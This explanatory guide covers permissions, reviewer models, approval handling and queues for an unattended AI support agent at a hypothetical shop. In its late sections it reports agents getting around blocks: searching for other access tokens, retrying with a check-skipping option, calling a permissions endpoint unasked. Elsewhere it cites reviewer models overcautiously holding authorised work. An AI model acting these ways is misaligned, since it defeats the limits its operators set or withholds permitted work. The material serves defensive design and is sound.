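A customer asks for a $90 refund on an order that the agent sent to a new address last week. Rules 3 and 6 both match, but rule 3 comes first, so the software saves a draft and staff decide in the morning. If the shop had put its permissions above its exceptions, the agent would have issued the refund.

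Another customer wants to close an account. They last changed their email address two years ago, and the agent has deactivated one account so far tonight. Rule 8 allows the deactivation, and the 14-day delay begins.

The third customer would rather have a gift card than a refund. The rules don't mention gift cards because nobody at the shop thought of them, but last week an engineer connected the agent to a new sales system that can issue them. Rule 9 therefore blocks the request, and the customer waits until morning. If rule 9 allowed whatever the other rules did not mention, the agent could issue a gift card for any amount, and none of it would count towards the $3,000.

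Each time something new comes up, the default loses the shop a little goodwill, and staff see in the morning which rule is missing. If the shop decides to allow gift cards, it should count them towards the same nightly total as refunds.

### Whose key, and for how long

The agent should have its own account with the payment service. If it used the head of support's login, the records could not show which of them had paid a refund, and the shop could not lock out the agent without also locking out the head of support.

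An agent's key should grant only the access the agent needs, unlike the token used in the PocketOS deletion. According to UT Austin, one credential in the SaaStr incident gave access to both the development and live databases, so only an instruction to freeze all changes protected the customers' records.

Auth0 recommends credentials that expire within minutes. In its design, the software around the model requests a token only after a refund has passed the policy checks. The token covers refunds for that one customer, and the software discards it after use. The model never holds the token, so no prompt can make the model reveal it. Someone who stole the token from the surrounding software could use it for only a few minutes, and only for refunds to that customer.

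Short token lifetimes protect the shop mainly against stolen tokens. They do little about an agent that has misread the returns policy, since each mistaken refund passes the same checks and gets a fresh token. The cap on total refunds per night limits that loss.

An agent with a valid credential may still need approval before using it. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud services, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and a separate run mode setting determines whether it asks before it acts. Microsoft describes four combinations of these settings for actions that change something.

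| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has permission | Asks for consent, then acts | Acts, then reports |
| Agent lacks permission | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

When nobody is there to answer, the agent gets something done in only one of the four cases. If a team switches a nightly job to autonomous mode but forgets to grant a permission, it will find in the morning that the agent has been waiting for access.

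The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A team may grant broad permissions because a person approves every action, and months later someone turns on autonomous mode without reviewing those permissions. Microsoft's defaults make this mistake easier. New scheduled tasks default to autonomous, but they still need approval because an overall ceiling defaults to review. Raising that ceiling for one trusted task may let others act without approval, so whoever raises it should check every other scheduled task.

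### How rules decay

People loosen rules because a blocked command annoys them immediately, while the danger of an exception shows up later, if at all. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an agent that may use Python freely can delete files or send data without needing any other permission.

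Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of users who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who had written a rule had written an extremely broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had written an extremely broad rule. Either way, the practice is common. Anthropic also says that "that share" is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, though the same ambiguity applies.

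Developers probably add these rules when they get tired of approving the same test script, because allowing all of Python is quicker than describing one script. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

People who understand the risk do this too. In UT Austin's lecture, the instructor shows the settings on their own laptop, which allow every shell command except about 20 that are well known to be disastrous. The instructor relies instead on habits, such as keeping copies of all work elsewhere and reviewing each change, and warns students not to start with these settings. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is around to practise those habits.

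At the shop, a courier might move its tracking page one evening, and an engineer might let the agent contact any website so that it can keep answering tickets. Allowing only the courier's new address would also keep the agent working, and the rule would take just a few minutes longer to write. If the engineer needs a broad exception, it should expire automatically the next morning.

### What fixed checks achieve, and what they cost

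Reddy and colleagues measured fixed checks in the most detail. They used a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the bookings in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. They then added four checks that compared each proposed change with the policy and the booking records.

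Running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, the agent completed 29.6% of its attempts correctly without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test and the uncertainty is large. They also tested the checks on the same tasks they had written them for, which may inflate the results.

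The checks helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

Individual checks varied greatly. Reddy and colleagues examined the four checks and one other candidate, and counted a block as correct if the task's reference solution avoided the blocked action.

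| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the change follow the baggage allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change follow the basic-economy rules? | 18 | 15 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. Whether a check like that is worth using depends on what it protects. On the shop's invented figures, sending 42 refunds to staff at $2 each would cost $84 and save at most $80, the value of two mistaken refunds. If the same check guarded immediate account deletions at $5,000 a mistake, the same $84 could save up to $10,000.

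Blocking a bad action does not finish the customer's task. In one of the airline tasks, a check repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. In *AgentLTL* (2026), however, models rarely repeated a call after software blocked it and explained why. The repeat rate was at most 4.08% for any type of rule, though the models may still have tried something else that was no better.

*SOCpilot* (2026) covers 800 runs in which models planned responses to security incidents. Models from different companies broke the same written policy at different rates, and a fixed check brought violations close to zero for all of them. That drop was almost certain, because the check tested for the same rule the models were breaking. The more useful finding is that the plans still covered their tasks after the check removed the forbidden steps.

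Someone has to keep the checks correct. *NOMOS* describes hand-written checks as moving the bottleneck from the model to the person who maintains the policy. If the shop extends its returns period for Christmas and nobody updates the software, the agent will refuse valid refunds every night. *NOMOS* tries to reduce this work by having a model translate the written policy into checks, which other software verifies before they take effect.

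Fixed checks are easy to try out. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) ran one on 2,975 recorded tool calls and got the same decision on every call when it simulated checking before the action as when it checked afterwards. Before switching on a revised refund rule, the shop could therefore run last month's requests through it and see which customers it would have turned away.

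Duplicate checks add upkeep and sometimes do harm. When Reddy and colleagues added checks to a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, successes fell from 40 out of 64 to 37. The difference could be due to chance, but they trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. The shop should put each rule in one place, as close as possible to the step that moves the money, and duplicate only the few rules whose failure would be serious, such as the one on the nightly total.

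The shop's rule set leaves out two of its authority levels. The agent may not promise a refund or turn one down without a person deciding. Software can send the message that confirms a payment, but the agent writes the rest of each reply in its own words. A fixed rule that searched those replies for the word "refund" would stop a harmless question about which refund the customer means, but let through a promise like "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket".

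## Using a second model where fixed rules cannot decide

Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode counts a developer's request to "force-push this branch" as permission to force-push, but not a request to "clean up the repo" (the project's files and their history). A force-push replaces the shared copy of a branch with the developer's own and can erase colleagues' work. A coding agent may propose the same force-push command after either request, and a rule that matches only the command's text must allow it in both cases or block it in both.

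The shop has the same problem with its agent's replies. "Yes, we'll do that" is harmless if the customer asked for a tracking number, but it is an unauthorised promise if the customer asked for $200. A reviewer model that reads the question and the answer together might be able to distinguish the two cases.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies its fixed rules first. Deny rules block some actions, and narrow allow rules approve others. The agent can also usually read files, and edit those in its working folder, without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests that no rule covers, go to the reviewer model.

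The design Anthropic described in March 2026 reviews an action in two steps. First, the model answers only yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions clear the first step, so the slower second step seldom runs.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer caught less overreach. When it provided only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.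 Because the reviewer does not see results, it cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job by its number looked the number up or invented it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually gets the name of the rule that applied. Some rules apply regardless of what the user wants, such as the rule against sending private data outside the company. Others allow an action if a written exception covers it or the user names that exact action. The rule on force-pushes is of the second kind, so the reviewer allows a force-push if the developer asked for one, but not if the developer only wanted a tidy project.

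A reviewer that interprets the request correctly may still fail to predict what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated working area, runs the command there, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

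With Caper, 6.7% of 682 simulated tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, with an OpenAI model in place of its usual reviewer. The method works only on actions whose effects software can reverse, so the shop could use it to try out a change to a copy of its order records, but not a payment.

### Which products use a reviewer by default

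Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan when a person opens a session in a terminal or VS Code, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November. Scripted runs, the kind a team would schedule overnight, start in Manual mode and deny any call that needs approval. An unattended job therefore gets a reviewer model only if somebody turns it on.

Three other companies document similar features, in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* and Snowflake's *Permission modes*.

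| Product | Reviewer on by default? | What the reviewer goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Yes in interactive sessions, no in scripted runs | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions |
| OpenAI's Codex, May 2026 | No | Messages, tool calls and their results, plus its own read-only checks |
| Mistral's Vibe, November 2026 | No, and still rolling out | User's request and the inputs to the tool |
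| Snowflake's CoCo, December 2026 | No, a preview feature | User's requests and earlier actions in the session |

The Codex entry relies on *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), which lists the user as the default reviewer as of May. The entry may be out of date, because a release on 5 August changed how approvals work for models with strong cybersecurity abilities, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026).

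OpenAI calls its feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewer only handles requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. That description is fair when someone is there to answer requests, but when the agent runs unattended at night, the swap gives it more authority, as the comparison of Codex's modes showed.

None of these companies presents the reviewer as sufficient protection by itself. Mistral warns that its feature is "a classifier, not a sandbox", because a call the model judges safe runs with the user's full access. OpenAI runs Codex internally with the reviewer on, but also requires a sandbox and restricts which websites the agent can reach. Snowflake recommends ordinary approvals for overnight automations, even though the job may stall. It suggests running a new automation once while someone is there to approve the tools it needs.

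### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. Anthropic published the rates of both errors in March 2026, measured on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
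| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduced the number of blocked ordinary actions from about 850 to about 40. It also allowed some harmful actions that the fast check had caught.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the errors cost. Suppose four of the shop's 400 replies each night contain an unauthorised promise that would cost the shop $40, and Anthropic's rates for ordinary and overreaching actions also apply to replies. With both checks, the reviewer would hold about two harmless replies a night and miss 0.68 promises on average. With the fast check alone, it would hold about 34 harmless replies and miss 0.26 promises. If each held reply takes $2 of staff time, the fast check alone would cost about $64 more a night and prevent about $17 more in losses. The shop should use both checks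 unless a typical promise would cost it more than about $150.

The 17% is the least certain figure in the table because it represents only about nine misses out of 52. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which for the shop means between about 130 and 440 missed promises a year. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but only because Anthropic could generate 1,000 of them.

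Those intervals account for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They leave out overreach that nobody noticed, and a reviewer may well miss a larger share of that overreach. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

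OpenAI's results look better but rest on invented cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The snapshot shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 actions it should have refused.

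### The flagged-session comparison

Test cases cannot show whether a reviewer model reduces harm in daily use. Anthropic looked for evidence in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how serious the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

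Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that alone could produce the gap. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in either group, so readers cannot rule this out.

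People also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might stay in manual mode because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The grader may also share the reviewer's mistakes. If both treat a vague request as permission, the reviewer will let a harmful action through and the grader will record that the user asked for it. The comparison has some value because it comes from real work, but it only weakly supports the claim that auto mode caused the difference.

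### Results from outside testers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the risks were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions in the study, 160 reached the reviewer model, which missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among them and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

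Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose, so they do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. The shop should still worry about the higher figure, because customers write in a hurry and leave things out. Its tickets may therefore resemble those ambiguous requests more than they resemble a software engineer's instructions.

Two companies that worked with Anthropic tested deliberate attacks. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model using Auto-review, though OpenAI has since updated that feature. The Trajectory result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer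 works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode.

Reviewers can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test by Serdar and Mertayak in which models that misjudged an action held authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. The balance seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the kind of case, so an error rate measured in coding may not apply to customer support.

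### Reading too much into a request

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the next.

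A better description of dangerous commands would not fix this, because the reviewer had already identified them as dangerous. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Requiring explicit consent for everything will block actions that users did ask for, while accepting hints as consent will allow actions they never considered.

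Anthropic's current guidance requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. But the reviewer model has to decide whether a message meets this standard, so it can still make the same mistake.

The reviewer can also stop enforcing a restriction the user has stated. If the user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes by rereading that message each time. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation to save space and drop the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that has to hold. This is especially sensible for overnight runs.

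### When the user is a ticket or a schedule

Auto mode treats the user's messages as the source of permission. That works when the user is a developer with authority over the project. In the shop, a customer's ticket starts the run. If the software passes that ticket to the reviewer as the user's message, the reviewer may count "refund my $900 order to a new card" as consent because it names the exact action.

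The customer can consent to some things, such as closing their own account once the shop has confirmed who they are, but not to spending the shop's money. Unless the reviewer were told whose permission counts, it would get this wrong even if it understood every sentence correctly.

Anthropic met a version of this problem in Claude Code, where one agent can give work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go, so every task appears to have the user's authorisation. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the real user asked for. The shop could do the equivalent by labelling the ticket as a customer's claim and taking permission only from the shop's own written rules.

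A scheduled job has a different weakness, which is that its instruction can become outdated. Suppose an engineer writes "remove old test orders every Sunday" in March, and in September the shop starts labeling orders from a new product trial as test orders too. Each Sunday after that, the reviewer would treat the instruction as consent to delete orders the engineer never had in mind. A written limit would help, such as a list of the test accounts whose orders the job may delete.

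The shop can avoid much of the trouble by giving the reviewer a check that does not involve consent. Before a reply goes out, the reviewer could receive the ticket, the draft and the payment system's record, then check whether the draft promises money or an exception that the record does not confirm. It needs the ticket to interpret a reply such as "yes, we'll do that". Its instructions should tell it to treat the ticket as evidence that cannot change the rules. Wu, Chen and colleagues give Caper's reviewer a similar instruction about the commands and files it examines. A customer could still try to mislead the reviewer, but could no longer authorise a promise just by asking for it.

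### The authority a reviewer can support

A reviewer model is safest when it can only block actions that the fixed checks have already allowed. A mistaken approval then cannot raise a limit. If the shop used a reviewer to look for suspicious refunds and it missed all of them, the agent could still pay out no more than $3,000 in a night.

| Authority level | What a reviewer model can contribute |
|---|---|
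| Forbidden | It can catch actions that fixed rules cannot recognise, such as a promise in a reply, but removing the tool or the key is better where possible |
| Prepare only | It can point out doubtful drafts to staff |
| Wait for approval | It can turn down bad proposals before staff see them, but cannot give the approval |
| Act within limits | It can stop an action that is within the limits but does not fit the case |
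| Act freely | Very little, since mistakes are cheap and every review adds cost and delay |

A reviewing model helps most at the "act within limits" level. For example, it can flag a $75 claim that passes every fixed check even though the customer's story contradicts itself. At the "wait for approval" level, replacing the person with a model would change the action's level without anyone having decided to. It would also not satisfy the law where it requires a human decision.

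Using a reviewer to justify a higher level is riskier, as account deletion shows. On the shop's invented figures, the expected loss per request is $25 for immediate deletion without any check and $5.20 with the 14-day delay. Replacing the delay with a reviewer that missed 17% of the mistakes would make the expected loss slightly lower, at $4.25. But if the reviewer missed 81%, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, the expected loss would be $20.25. The shop has no evidence yet about which rate is closer to its own, and the delay protects customers even if the reviewer misses every mistake.

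Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. In an unattended run, that means leaving the change until someone is at work. The shop can have a reviewer model read every reply overnight, but a person should still approve permanent account deletions and any change to the live order database.

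## What the agent does when it reaches a limit

At 2 a.m. a customer asks the shop for a $140 refund. Following the shop's rules, the software saves the refund as a draft for staff instead of paying it. The ticket is still open and the customer expects an answer, so the shop has to decide in advance what the agent does next.

### Four responses

| Response | When it suits | What it can leave half finished |
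|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action and let the agent continue | The rest of the ticket doesn't depend on the action | Later steps that assume the refused one happened |
| Offer a safer substitute | A smaller or reversible version exists, such as deactivating an account | A customer who got less than they asked for |
| Hold the action for a person | The action matters and can wait | A proposal whose facts may change before anyone reads it |
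| End the run | Refusals keep coming, or the agent has misunderstood the task | Anything the agent had started, perhaps with no message to the customer |

If the customer also wants a tracking number for another order, the agent can send it while the refund waits. But the customer may instead want to close the account once the refund is made. If the agent deactivates the account while the refund is still waiting, the customer can't log in to see what has happened to their money. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for software that checks agents' actions, under which only independent actions may go ahead while another waits. The shop could apply a simple version of this by never letting the agent deactivate an account with a refund outstanding.

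A refusal is more useful if it comes with the options that are still open. If the agent learns only that refunds stop at $100, it may pay $100 of the $140. The shop allows one refund per order, so staff would then have to pay the other $40 by hand. It would be better to tell the agent that it can both save a draft and let the customer know a person will decide. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that does this for sensitive information. When the system refuses a call, it lists every route the policy permits, and the agent or a person picks at most one. One route lets the agent read a raw ticket but permanently removes its ability to send anything to a public destination.

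An agent can keep working while one of its actions is on hold. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent gets a reference number and an estimated wait, and can then do other work or tell the user that the request is pending. The shop's agent would tell the customer at 2 a.m. that a person will look at the refund after nine.

Ending a run does more harm when the run contains more work. If one run handles all 400 tickets and stops at 2 a.m., every later customer waits, whereas giving each ticket its own run limits the loss to one ticket. A run can also stop or crash after the agent pays a refund but before it tells the customer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based mainly on the author's own product, recommends logging an action before it runs and treating its outcome as unknown after a crash. The shop's software should therefore check with the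 payment system whether the refund went through before trying again.

### What products do when nobody answers

Joshi's rule for unattended runs is to refuse immediately any action that would need approval, because no one is there to answer the request and it would wait forever. Joshi's harness counts a person as present only if the work began with a message that person typed, so a scheduled job counts as unattended. The shop would need a stricter test, because customers type the tickets but cannot approve refunds.

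When a script starts Mistral's Vibe, it too refuses every call that needs approval, and it switches off the tool the agent uses to ask questions. When someone is present and the reviewer model is on, Vibe first sends a risky call back to the agent with a reason, so the agent can try something safer. It asks the user only if the agent keeps making risky calls or repeats the same one, or if the reviewer model cannot produce a verdict.

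In scripted runs, Claude Code also denies calls that need approval, but Anthropic has changed what happens when its reviewer model keeps blocking the agent. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, three blocks in a row or 20 in total stopped the agent so that a person could step in. If nobody was there, the run ended. Anthropic's current documentation lists the same thresholds, but says that an unattended run continues after reaching them, without the blocked action. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes terminal sessions behave similarly. It denies any call that would otherwise wait for an answer and lets the agent keep working.

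When the agent continues after a block, a few mistaken blocks no longer end the night's work. But an agent that keeps trying for a forbidden result can now do so all night. A team that relied on the old behaviour as a safeguard should count refusals itself. The shop, for example, could end a ticket's run after three refusals and leave the ticket for staff.

If nobody answers a HiveMQ approval request within five minutes, the agent carries out the action, skips it for the current cycle or cancels it, depending on the settings. In its guide, HiveMQ describes its strictest lane, "controlled", as one where nothing runs without explicit approval. But setting a timeout action for that lane is optional, and the default is "continue". A team should set "reject" explicitly, as the guide recommends, and then check what happens when nobody replies.

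### Why silence cannot count as consent

An agent that continues after a timeout treats silence as approval. Silence might be evidence that a request is acceptable if approvers were watching and usually objected to bad ones. At 2 a.m. nobody at the shop answers any request, so the lack of an objection is not evidence either way. The shop has already decided that the agent's judgement alone is not enough for this action, and nobody else has reviewed it during the five-minute wait. UT Austin's lecture states the rule as "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." Errico's specification likewise makes denial the default when a held action times out.

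Doing nothing can be harmful too. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks before stopping a production line that has failed its quality checks, and cancels the stop if nobody answers within ten minutes. If the line is turning out faulty goods, cancelling the stop could be the more expensive mistake. In that case, the factory should decide beforehand that the agent may stop the line by itself, within limits. This is better than requiring approval but letting the agent go ahead when nobody answers.

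When an approval request expires, the agent's proposal should lapse but the customer's request should stay open. Suppose the agent proposes a new address for a $300 order at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, and the shop holds the parcel back from that morning's 7 a.m. collection. Staff then have until 7 a.m. on Wednesday to decide. If they miss the deadline, sending the parcel to the old address would amount to rejecting the change, probably wrongly. The software should keep holding the parcel, move the ticket to the top of the queue and tell the customer about the delay. It should not file the same proposal again with a new deadline, because it could then keep renewing an overlooked case for weeks.

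Joshi recommends recording an unanswered request differently from a refused one. When a request times out, HiveMQ's system rejects it and records a refusal. With records like that, the head of support might conclude that staff had turned down 15 address changes that nobody had looked at.

### Approving at nine what the agent proposed at two

Two weeks ago, at 2 a.m., a customer asked the shop to delete their account, and the agent deactivated it. The 14 days end at 2 a.m. today, so the agent proposes permanent deletion. At 7:40 the customer writes that they want to keep the account after all. At 9:00 a staff member opens the proposal, sees that the account matches the original request, and approves the deletion.

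If the software treats that approval as an order, it deletes the account of someone who withdrew the request 80 minutes earlier. The safeguard has to be in how the software handles the approval. Telling staff to be more careful would not prevent this, because the member of staff did the comparison the shop had asked for.

When the agent reaches a limit at 2 a.m., the software should store the agent's exact proposed action, including the account number, where the agent cannot edit it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's steps. In four of the eight where they could measure this, the action could change between approval and execution. A UT Austin lecture shows a common protection, in which the software computes a short fingerprint of the proposal, ties the approval to it, and refuses to act if the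 action no longer matches the fingerprint.

The approver also needs to see the action's real effect. An agent might summarise the deletion as "closing an inactive account as requested" and leave out $60 of store credit, so the software should build the description from the stored action and the shop's records. Kodathala and colleagues tested both kinds of description with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of misleading requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read one built from the actual call. With the second kind, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled the misleading ones, though the researchers attribute most of those refusals to a flaw in their test materials. The study included no human approvers, so the size of the improvement may differ for the shop's staff.

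Each approval should work only once, and only for a short time. In UT Austin's example, an approval lapses 15 minutes after the person gives it, so the proposal can wait seven hours for an answer and the approval will still be valid when the software uses it. Single use is easy to get wrong. In five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on one approval. That does no extra harm if the action is deleting an account, but a repeated $140 refund could cost the shop another $140.

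None of this would protect the customer's account, because the action is unchanged and the approval is new. The software also has to check the facts again just before it acts. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval never authorises an action directly. The software adds the approval to the information it has and evaluates the action again under the same rules.

That second check has to cover the right facts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which one agent session queued a change to a file for approval, and another session then saved a newer version of the file. When the software released the queued change, it rechecked the user, the file, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer one.

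With a check like that, the software would also delete the customer's account, since the account number and everyone's permissions haven't changed since 2 a.m. The software has to find out whether the customer still wants the deletion. It doesn't need to interpret the 7:40 message, because the shop can make any new message from the customer void the approval and send the case back to staff. The cancellation link should also keep working until the deletion happens. The last check and the deletion must be a single step in the database, or a customer who clicks the link after the check but before the deletion will still lose the account.

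In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane and Yerramsetti (2026) ran 42 scripted cases through a system that rechecks approvals. The system identified 15 approvals that later events had made invalid, and it held 14 of the actions before they took effect. The other action had already happened, so the system could only compensate for it. Bhadane and Yerramsetti appear to work for a company that sells such software, and they wrote the order of events themselves, so the cases don't show how often approvals become invalid in real use.

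### The morning queue

Anything the agent holds or drafts overnight waits for the person who starts at nine. The figures below are invented and based on three minutes a case. In the stricter version, every refund and change of address has to wait, and the reviewer model runs only its fast check, which holds more replies that are harmless.

| Waiting at 9 a.m. | The shop's levels | Stricter version |
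|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 4 | 60 |
| Changes of address | 4 | 15 |
| Replies the reviewer model held | 5 | 38 |
| Permanent deletions | 2 | 2 |
| Possible refusals and requests no rule covers | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 120 |
| Share of 400 tickets | 5% | 30% |
| Staff time | 1 hour | 6 hours |

One person can clear the first queue by 10 a.m. In the second, the last customer gets a decision at 3 p.m. if the worker takes no break and does nothing else. If the shop can spare only an hour a day, staff can either give each case 30 seconds or clear 20 and leave 100. If they clear 20 a day and another 120 arrive each night, 700 cases are waiting after a week.

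Both queues contain the same two permanent deletions, which make up one case in 10 in the short queue and one in 60 in the long one. Most of the other cases in the long queue are routine refunds and harmless replies. Reviewers tend to become less attentive as the number of prompts grows, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to compare an account with a request from two weeks ago.

A small drop in quality could make the deletion review cost more than it saves. On the shop's figures, the mistakes that customers don't catch cost an average of $5 per deletion request, and three minutes of staff time costs $1.50, so the review pays for itself only if staff catch at least 30% of those mistakes. Making 56 more refunds wait could weaken the check on deletions, where a mistake costs far more.

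The shop should therefore consider the effect on the whole queue when it decides whether an action must wait for staff. The $100 thresholds already keep most cases out of the queue, and staff can review the deletions first. But a long queue does not make an action safer, so it is a poor reason by itself to let the agent act alone. If an action is too dangerous for the agent to take alone and too common for staff to review, the shop can forbid it overnight, run that part of the service only in staffed hours, or pay for more reviewers.

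The queue also needs a cap. Kodathala and colleagues found no cap on pending approvals in any of the seven runtimes where they could test for one, and in five runtimes a single turn of the model produced 20 requests. Errico's specification requires a cap. The shop might choose 40 cases, which is two hours of work and twice the normal number. If the queue reaches 40 in one night, a fault is more likely than an unusual set of customers, so the software should stop the agent and leave the remaining tickets for staff.

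### When the agent tries another way

Developers want agents to get past ordinary obstacles, and an agent may treat a limit as one more obstacle. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes his team's test of a company assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried the endpoint that grants permissions, which is the address where software sends permission changes.

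Anthropic gives similar examples adapted from its incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. A blocked agent in auto mode is instructed to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. This is sensible, but the agent must still judge whether its new approach is safer or a workaround.

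The shop can tell a safer path from a workaround by its effect. After the software refuses to pay a $140 refund, saving a draft is safer because a person still decides. Paying two $70 refunds, issuing a $140 gift card or running a script that calls the payment service would all give the customer the $140 that the software refused. The refusal has to cover all three, whatever tool the agent uses.

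In Vuppala's design, the application that holds the permission enforces the limit. The agent's connection can check who has access but cannot change it. A separate service holds the credential for making changes, and it acts only on an approval in the workflow record. If the agent tries to change access itself, the application refuses, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to the attempt. The refusal goes into a log that the agent cannot edit.

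Some systems make it easy for an agent to undo a refusal. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents and four ways to respond when it denies access. In one, the agent retries until the software has automatically set the right permissions. According to the paper, it is most secure for users to set permissions by hand and for the agent to ask for any it lacks or skip the action.

An approval rule can also fail to cover a new way of taking an action. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since 9 November calls from Claude Code's "mods" (add-ons that Claude can write itself) have not triggered a permission prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for them. Deny rules still apply. In an unattended run, "ask" and "deny" usually have the same result, so a team could easily leave a forbidden action under an ask rule and not notice the mistake until a mod carries out the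 action.

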